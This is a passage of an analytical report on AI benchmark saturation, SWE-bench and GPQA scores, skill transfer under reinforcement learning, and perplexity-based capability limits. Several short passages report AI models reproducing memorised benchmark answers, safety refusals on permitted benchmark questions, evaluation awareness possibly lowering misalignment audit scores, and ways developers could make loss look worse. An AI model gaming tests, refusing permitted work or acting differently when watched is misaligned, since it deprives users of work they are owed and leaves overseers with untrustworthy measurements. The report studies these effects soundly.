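Correlations also fall when we look only at models with similar scores, an effect called range restriction. Take standardised scores in coding and science with a correlation of r. Coding accounts for r² of the variance in science, and the remaining 1 − r² is scatter around the trend line. Now keep only a group of models whose coding scores spread u times as widely as before, where u is less than 1. In this group coding accounts for r² × u², but the scatter is as large as ever. The new correlation is

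r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.80 and the spread in coding shrinks to 30%, then

r′ = 0.24 / √(0.36 + 0.0576) = 0.37

An extra point in coding still predicts the same gain in science, but the correlation falls because the variation in science scores that coding predicts shrinks while the scatter around it doesn't. Smaller numbers alone wouldn't lower the correlation, since multiplying every coding score by 0.3 leaves it at 0.80. A ceiling has a similar effect because it squeezes strong models' scores together while luck and faulty tasks still move them around.

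The formula assumes that the slope and scatter are the same all along the line, which is often false. In Amin's corrected panel, the 18 models above 72% in coding have 13% of the full panel's spread. The formula predicts that the correlation will drop from 0.85 in the full panel to 0.21 among these models, but it drops only to 0.64. Their scatter is 4.1 points instead of 7.4, and their line is about twice as steep. So the formula shows why a correlation might fall among the top models, but it doesn't reliably predict by how much.

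Amin attributes the lack of a visible correlation among models from before 2025 to this effect, but the bigger problem is that there are only five of them. Their coding scores span 32 points, not much less than the 39 points of the later models.

### The rise of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. Kaliaperumal (2026) estimates in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* that the odds of solving a task have since grown almost sixfold each year. The scores below, from Kaliaperumal, Amin and OpenAI, include both developers' own results and independent ones.

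| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company noted that the best score had risen by only 6 points in six months and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

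OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found major faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description left open. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

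OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and roughly identified the version of the software that had introduced it.

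If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Opus 5 failed only about 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, unless the evaluators had repaired some of the tests. The model may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what the hidden tests check. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "flawed" but estimates a lower error rate, 5–10%. Even at that rate, the last few points on the benchmark would be weak evidence of skill at repairing software.

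The slowdown that worried OpenAI was temporary. The best score rose by 14 points between February and June, so the benchmark had not reached its ceiling at 81%. Some of that rise probably came from contamination, but harder tests show that coding skill was improving too.

#### The gap to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks and, according to OpenAI, less contamination. Models score much lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and 69.2%.

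Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, call this gap a measure of "benchmark inflation", but it can't measure only that, because harder tasks would lower scores even if no model had ever seen an answer. They also note that the Pro scores come from developers. When Scale, the company behind Pro, ran the tests itself, comparable models scored only about 59–61%, though it had not yet tested the June models.

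The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which a largely automated review flagged 200 tasks as broken and human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the faults can raise scores. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

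### Both benchmarks in late 2026

In independent runs by Vals AI, the four leading models from June and July scored between 93.4% and 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro reached 96.4%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first on GPQA Diamond with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash second with 95.3%, a difference of about two questions. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5 in June, called the benchmark saturated and said it planned to stop reporting scores on it.

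The pair that Amin used to compare coding with science can therefore no longer separate the leading models on either skill.

### Amin's saturation ratio

Amin proposed a saturation ratio to detect this early. It divides the spread of the top five models' scores (highest minus lowest) on an old benchmark by the spread on a newer or more informative one. Amin considers the old benchmark no longer able to separate models when the ratio is below 0.2. The published ratio for SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond is 1.3 / 9.1 = 0.14.

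The result depends on which five models we choose:

| Five models | Coding spread | Science spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 1.3 | 9.1 | 0.14 |
| Best at coding, all 34 models | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.10 |
| Best at coding, Amin's core set of 23 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 0.06 |
| The same, with Claude Sonnet 4.6's score corrected | 1.3 | 9.1 | 0.14 |
| Best at science, all 34 models | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.53 |
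| Each benchmark's own top five | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Best at coding, with the five April models added | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.96 |

No choice of top five models from Amin's printed table reproduces both published figures. We can reproduce both only by using the core set and correcting Sonnet 4.6's science score, so Amin probably calculated the ratio with a different score for Sonnet 4.6 than the one printed.

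A more important problem is that selecting the five models with the highest coding scores itself makes those scores similar. Suppose 34 models take two unrelated tests, and the scores on both follow the same bell curve. The top five on the first test will typically span about 1.0 standard deviations on that test and 2.3 on the second. The ratio of the first span to the second would be about 0.4, even though neither test is close to saturation.

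Choosing the five best models in science instead makes GPQA Diamond look like the more compressed benchmark. Using each benchmark's own top five is fairer and is also the most literal reading of Amin's definition. That gives 0.30, which is above the threshold.

The April models make the ratio look even less reliable. Amin's table includes Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 87.6% in coding, almost 7 points more than any earlier model in the table. Adding it raises the ratio from 0.10 to 0.81, and adding the other four April models raises it to 0.96. The top coding scores were close together in March because several developers had reached about 80% at the same time, and much higher scores were still possible.

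### Four predictions about saturation

Four of Amin's seven predictions are about benchmarks that stop separating models and the benchmarks that replace them. Three are due by the end of December 2026 and one a year later. They involve two more benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Prediction | Counts as a pass | Counts as a failure | On 5 December 2026 |
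|---|---|---|---|
| 1. SWE-bench Verified saturates | Top-five spread below 2 points, with GPQA Diamond's above 5 | SWE-bench spread above 5 | Neither |
| 2. IFEval becomes informative | Correlation with GPQA Diamond above 0.6 on at least 8 models | Correlation below 0.3, or fewer than 5 models | Open |
| 6. IFEval saturates (due December 2027) | Top-ten spread below 3 points, with HLE's above 15 | IFEval spread above 8 | Open |
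| 7. HLE correlates more with GPQA Diamond than with SWE-bench | The higher correlation is with GPQA Diamond, on at least 10 models | The higher correlation is with SWE-bench | Open |

Prediction 1 was right that SWE-bench Verified would saturate. In August, the highest known Vals AI score was 97.0%, the third-highest was 96.2%, and the fifth was at least 93.4%, so the top five spanned between 0.8 and 3.6 points. The prediction still misses its pass criterion because GPQA Diamond saturated too. At least five models have scored 94.1% or more on GPQA, and the best has scored 96.3%, so the top five there span at most 2.2 points. The top five SWE-bench models would span the required 5 points or more on GPQA only if one of them were unusually weak at science. Under the same criteria, the prediction would also have failed in April, when Opus 4.7 widened the SWE-bench spread to 7 points.

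For prediction 2, Amin had IFEval scores for only four models, and this lack of data would itself count as a failure if nobody added more. Range restriction is also a problem. Amin describes IFEval scores as already between 87% and 94%, which is an odd starting point for a benchmark that is supposed to become newly informative, and GPQA Diamond scores are now close together too.

Prediction 7 was almost decided when Amin made it. Across nine models, HLE had a correlation of 0.89 with GPQA Diamond and 0.65 with SWE-bench Verified, so the prediction needed only one more model. But with so few models, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. On a panel of the newest models, the outcome may depend mostly on which benchmark stopped separating models first, because the one with more compressed scores will tend to have the lower correlation with HLE.

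Prediction 6 has a year left. The three models whose IFEval scores Amin gives span 6.5 points, which is between the two limits. In R&D World's June comparison, the four models with HLE scores without tools ranged from 41.4% to 59.0%, so the HLE half of the prediction looks plausible so far.

### Information left in solved tasks

After a benchmark's scores saturate, each attempt still produces a transcript of the model's reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether transcripts of solved tasks can show which models are more capable.

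The researchers simulated saturation with older data. For each half-year, they took the three strongest models from the previous half-year and called a task saturated if all three had solved it. The remaining tasks were the hard set. They then measured each new model's capability on the hard set with item response theory, which estimates models' capabilities and tasks' difficulties together. The ECI uses a similar method, but with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks.

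The tests measured how well different methods could predict this capability from easy tasks alone. The methods received only transcripts in which the new model had solved a saturated task, so the score contained no information. The tests covered science, maths, coding and cybersecurity, with 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026.

The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time, one from the new model and one from an older model of known capability.

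| Field | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The average error was about a fifth of the baseline's. Scoring transcripts one at a time did much worse (1.01), as did predicting from simple features such as length (0.86). In coding, cybersecurity and science, hiding the model's reasoning made the error three to four times as large.

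But the baseline was easy to beat. It assumed that every new model was exactly as capable as the average model of the previous half-year, although new models are usually better. A baseline that added the usual half-year of progress would have been a harder test. The improvement was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models in early 2025. In maths, the comparisons greatly underestimated these models, with a squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period. The method may therefore break down when a new kind of model appears, which is also when a saturated score is least informative.

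### Has the skill stalled or has the test run out?

A flat score can mean either, and the best way to find out which is to check a harder test of the same skill. Fable 5 came out soon after Opus 4.8, and both have scores on three coding benchmarks. The APEX-SWE scores come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain in points | Odds of success multiplied by |
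|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| APEX-SWE | 45.3% | 65.5% | 20.2 | 2.3 |

In points, the gain on APEX-SWE is three times the gain on SWE-bench Verified, but the odds of success roughly doubled on all three benchmarks. Converting scores to odds makes a gain near the ceiling easier to recognise. It doesn't correct for luck or faulty tasks, and at a score of 97% the odds depend on about 15 failures.

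Reading the leading models' failures helps show whether they can still improve on a benchmark. If they all fail the same few tasks, and engineers find that the tests reject correct answers, the benchmark can no longer separate them. But models that fail different tasks, each of which others can solve, still have room to improve.

Refusals also need checking, since a safety filter can lower a model's score without reducing its skill. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when Vals AI counted its refusals as failures. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. R&D World attributes the difference to safety refusals in about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts.

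A real stall in progress would produce flat scores on several tests where models could still score higher. GPT-6.2 Astra's flat result on the Coding Agent Index may be an example, because its predecessor scored 62 in September, which left plenty of room for improvement.

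## Whether progress in one skill brings progress in another

Transfer means that training on one skill improves another without further work on the second. A correlation between two skills doesn't show transfer, because a developer whose releases keep improving at both coding and science may have worked on both.

### Two explanations for the same correlations

Burnham, who found the "Claudiness" component, offers two explanations in the same Epoch AI article for why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers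 fund work on all of these abilities.

Progress in one AI skill sometimes brings progress in others and sometimes doesn't. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, however, learned to predict ordinary web text and then overtook specialised models at one language task after another.

A simple version of each world shows why scores alone can't tell them apart:

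deep: score = general ability + specific part

contingent: score = work done on that skill + specific part

Suppose some developers do more work than others, but each spreads its work evenly over all skills. The amount of work behind a model is then the same for every benchmark, just as general ability is, and the two equations differ only in what they call this shared term. If the shared term has a variance of 3 across models and the part specific to each benchmark has a variance of 1, then in both cases any two benchmarks correlate at 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and factor analysis would find one large factor.

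The two worlds differ when a developer works on only one skill. In the deep world, extra coding practice can raise a model's coding score only by raising its general ability, so its science score rises too. In the contingent world, the coding score can rise while the science score does not change.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Burnham finds stronger evidence in developers' spending on specialised training data for particular industries, but developers might buy that data even if training generalised well. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still presents both explanations as possible.

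Krakauer reviews a similar dispute about human intelligence, which psychologists have had for more than a century. In 1904, Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability as the common cause. Thomson replied in 1916 that each test may draw on a sample of many small mental processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. If each test used a random half of the processes, any two tests would share about half of theirs and correlate at about 0.5, even without a general ability. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out separate and reinforce each other as they develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. All three explanations predict positive correlations between tests.

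Under Thomson's and van der Maas's ideas, progress in one skill can bring progress in some others without a single ability behind all of them. Burnham's two worlds are therefore two extremes, with other possibilities between them.

### The same preparation for every model

Changing how models are trained and then comparing them can reveal more than correlations alone. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether rankings disagree because some models have had more practice for certain benchmarks. They used 61 open models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Before each benchmark, they gave every model the same extra training, called fine-tuning, on practice examples for that benchmark, which produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.

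| | No added preparation | Same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component's share of the variation | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

After the preparation, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Two benchmarks typically ranked about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders before the preparation, and about an eighth afterwards. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the two maths benchmarks, using a method that needs no training examples.

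Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what models can achieve after preparation, but their experiment doesn't measure transfer. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks and tested each fine-tuned version only on the benchmark it had practised for, so the results don't show whether practice on one maths benchmark helped with the other. The agreement between rankings seems to fit the deep world, but it would also appear in a contingent world if some models were better learners than others.

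There is good evidence that the capacity to learn is general. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models predicted recent text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv before fine-tuning. Among models without instruction training, the rankings on this measure were similar to the rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes any general factor look larger. All of the models also came out before 2025.

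The study gives another reason to be cautious about residuals. A model that falls below the trend in science may have been trained less on that kind of test, rather than being less capable in science.

### Training on maths and testing on everything else

Transfer is easier to measure by training a model on one skill and testing it on others. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The experiments isolate the effect of one stage of training, which Amin could only assume when splitting h.

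#### A gain in coding

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 49,000 maths problems and no coding problems. They then tested the models on AIME 2025, a school maths competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Model size | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.0% | 53.6% | 37.6% | 44.4% |
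| 14 billion parameters | 50.2% | 67.4% | 53.1% | 58.9% |

The smaller model gained 0.47 points in coding for each point it gained in maths, and the larger one gained 0.34. Coding improved on every type of problem, not only the mathematical ones. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found the same effect with stronger starting models. This result is incompatible with the strict contingent world.

But some of the gain may have come from learning to reason at greater length rather than from maths itself. Chen and colleagues raised the limit on answer length in stages during training, from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000.

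Training the models next on coding problems alone hardly changed their maths scores. The smaller model gained 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and lost 0.8 on AIME 2025. If both skills drew on a single ability, gains should transfer in both directions, but the maths training had come first and may have left little room for improvement.

#### A loss in medicine, law and finance

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 maths problems. They tested it on 16 benchmarks in maths, coding and knowledge-heavy fields such as medicine, law and finance. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points in maths but fell by 1.8 points across coding and the knowledge-heavy fields combined. Coding improved, so the loss came from the knowledge-heavy tasks. A copy of the model trained on 40,000 coding problems also got worse at those tasks.

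The starting model made a difference. When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy outside maths rose by 1.4 points.

They also compared 18 published RL models with the models their developers had started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. This is weaker evidence of failed transfer, because eight of the 18 got worse even in their own fields and so had no gain to transfer. Three models with losses of 23 to 28 points also pull down the average outside the training fields, although the median change there was still −2.5 points.

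#### The same lessons, opposite effects

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 48,000 maths problems to two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change for Qwen | Change for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition maths | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | +4.9 | −2.2 |
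| ACPBench | Planning | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Gemma's loss on GPQA Diamond is probably due to chance. In a separate run with 1,024 attempts per question instead of three, Gemma lost only 0.4 points, while Qwen gained 9.3. Gemma also learned less maths, so it had less to transfer.

The opposite changes in planning and tool use are harder to explain with a single ability. Part of the reason may be that Gemma had already received instruction training and Qwen had not.

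#### Imitation instead of trial and error

The training method matters as well as the subject. Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, in this case ones produced by a stronger model. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, far above the 33.1% it reached with RL. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, while RL raised it to 35.3%.

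Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, reported in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Training the model to imitate long worked solutions raised its average maths score from 27.7% to 49.8% but lowered its coding score from 29.7% to 21.9%.

This is strong evidence against the strict deep world, in which a model that gets much better at maths should get better at coding too. Some of the other losses from imitation are less convincing. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's score on a science benchmark fell from 42.2% to exactly zero, probably because its answers hit the 4,096-token limit or had the wrong format. The token limit for coding was eight times as high.

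#### Learning the skill or learning the format

Problems with format can also make transfer look larger than it is. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

Transferability Index = average relative gain outside maths / average relative gain in maths

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score. For transfer from maths to other kinds of reasoning, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6% for their RL model. Calculating the index from the scores in their table gives about 84%.

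Most of this comes from ACPBench, where the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues tested the same starting model on the same benchmark and got 54.3%. Their own maths training raised the score to 66.1%. The two teams' final scores are almost equal, so the starting scores probably differ because the teams ran the test differently. If we replace only the 10.7% with 54.3%, the index falls from 84% to 14%.

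Cheng and colleagues also found that after maths training, Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a text, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. Qwen is unlikely to have learned that much about reading from maths problems. More likely, it learned to give answers in the form the scoring program required.

#### Drawing out what a model already knows

RL may also bring out skills that a model acquired in pretraining but rarely used. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat prompts improved maths and coding nearly as much as RL on maths did. Chat prompts can't have taught the models much maths, so most of the improvement probably came from skills they already had.

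*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six fields and finds that maths, coding and science benefited most from training on other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training in the same field. The researchers suggest the same explanation, that models already learn a great deal about the first three fields in pretraining and almost any RL brings it out.

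Studies disagree about how much training on maths improves other skills. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained models on 1,000 problems from one field at a time. Training on tables raised accuracy in simulation by 14.6 points, while training on maths raised it by only 5.0. Maths was among the fields that transferred least overall. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that maths transferred best of four fields and improved results in all the others. Training on database queries lowered the maths result by 4.0 points.

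That study compared guaranteed minimum accuracies rather than the accuracies themselves, and the two lists of fields differ. Both findings could be right, because progress in a field can transfer well to some skills and badly to others.

### Strategies that tasks share

Cheng and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce both gains and losses. In their simplified model, a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes it favour the strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to other tasks that resemble those problems. With one training problem and two strategies, the rule is

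new odds = old odds × (factor by which training changed the odds)^overlap

Here "odds" means the odds of choosing one strategy over the other, and "overlap" measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two tasks are.

The same training can help one task and harm another. Suppose a model is equally likely to use algebra or to try every case, and maths training triples the odds that it uses algebra. On another task with an overlap of 0.5, those odds rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the model now chooses algebra 63% of the time. The share of correct answers rises from 50% to 63% if only algebra works on that task, but falls to 37% if only trying every case works.

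Cheng and colleagues looked for such a shift by comparing Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. The untrained model might have used some of these strategies in a larger sample, so they aren't necessarily new.

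This mechanism resembles Thomson's overlapping samples, with strategies in place of mental processes. It fits the experiments better than either of Burnham's worlds. Maths and coding often require similar reasoning, so training on maths helps with coding, while legal and medical questions depend more on knowledge and interpretation. But the experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and transfer could work differently in the much larger models at the top of leaderboards.

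### What would decide between the explanations

The explanations make different predictions for a new kind of benchmark and for a release trained heavily on one skill.

| | Deep world | Contingent world | Overlapping strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, unusual benchmark | Scores follow general capability from the start | Scores have little relation to general capability until developers train for the benchmark | Scores follow general capability if the tasks need familiar strategies |
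| Release trained heavily on coding | Other skills improve about as much as the population trend predicts | Only coding improves | Related skills improve, and others stay the same or get worse |

Burnham suggests testing the first prediction with an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on, but sees two problems. People outside the developers don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the best-known unusual benchmarks may not be typical of the rest.

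Low scores on some tasks don't rule out a general ability, which could exist and still be too weak for those tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and suggests that they struggle to. Anthropic reports that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly. It also found that newer models are substantially better at robotics. A general ability could explain that improvement, but developers may also have started training models for robotics.

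A high score from one model also can't show whether more generally capable models tend to score higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and invented a compact notation for them. This looks like general ability, but testing for a correlation requires several models released at about the same time. If the true correlation were 0.73, the typical value Epoch AI found between benchmarks, about 13 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

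A controlled version of the coding-heavy release would be more decisive. A developer could train two copies of a leading model identically, except that one gets much more coding practice, and then test both on science questions outside their training data. In Amin's corrected panel, a 10-point difference in coding goes with a difference of about 7 points in science. If the extra practice raised coding by 10 points, a science gain of about 7 points or more would favour the deep world, and no gain would favour the contingent world. A gain of 3 points would suggest that transfer accounts for less than half of the usual relation.

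The developer would need benchmarks on which both copies could still improve, which rules out SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. It would also need to test skills further from coding, such as legal analysis, because a gain in science alone could come from strategies that science and coding share.

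## Using one scale to judge a release

Because training can improve one skill and leave others unchanged, any single measure of capability will miss some changes. Leading developers are still discussing whether to base limits on a single measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would need adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

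### Perplexity as a yardstick

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. To measure perplexity, developers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would get 0.

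In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for perplexity because the many methods used in AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity also saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and developers can measure it before the later, possibly riskier stages of training.

OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

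Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The biggest is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning (RL). The figures below are from a Chinese news report on the reply, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

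| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked the release of GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The same problem occurs with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI rose from 130 to 140.5.

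But loss has been a much better guide recently. 机器之心 gives the loss and AECI of seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. The correlation between the two is −0.95. Both measures improved with time, which inflates the correlation, and seven models from one developer is a small sample. Still, loss seems to follow capability closely when developers make progress through pretraining, but hardly at all when they make it through RL.

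If a limit kept developers from lowering their models' losses, they would put more work into RL, and the correlation that made loss look like a good measure would probably weaken.

#### How much a limit would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without better prediction. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov fitted a trend that predicts ECI from log-perplexity and release date. At the same log-perplexity, ECI rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace would remain under a limit on log-perplexity (95% interval 35% to 75%).

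Ivanov concludes that a limit on pretraining could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading closed models. The remaining 52% may be an underestimate, because these developers were free to improve pretraining and RL together. If pretraining were capped, they could move people and computing power to RL and make faster progress there than before.

#### Making a model look worse

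Unlike a leaderboard, a limit gives developers a reason to make their models look worse. Making a model's loss look worse would have almost no effect on sales, because customers don't pay for low loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples of how to do this include changing the last phase of pretraining and leaving the test text in a format that the model hasn't learned. Neither has to make the finished product worse.

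A small mismatch can noticeably raise a model's log-perplexity. Suppose that for one token in a hundred, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% instead of 50%. Its log-perplexity rises by 0.01 × ln(0.5 / 0.001), or about 0.06. If OpenAI's figures use the same formula, a model that would otherwise score 0.76 would score 0.82. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

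Making a model look worse on a general index is harder, because the developer has to either weaken the product or misreport the results.

Even honest developers can report losses that aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that losses depend on the training data and on how a model splits text into tokens. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are therefore on different scales, and the companies would have to agree on a test before either could check the other against a common number. Some critics objected that OpenAI's test consists of code, which developers have emphasised more in recent models, but Ivanov found that replacing code with web text or other writing hardly changed the result for open-weight models.

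Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier RL, and a badly designed reward in RL can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits, the average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the largest. This is weak evidence that better pretraining makes models safer, because it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, which may be why it scored lower.

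California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a different single number, setting the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general index such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

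### Judging a release against the trend over time

Anthropic uses such an index to look for unusual progress. It introduced the method with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary. Anthropic fits a two-piece line to its best models' scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean the score now rises twice as fast as before.

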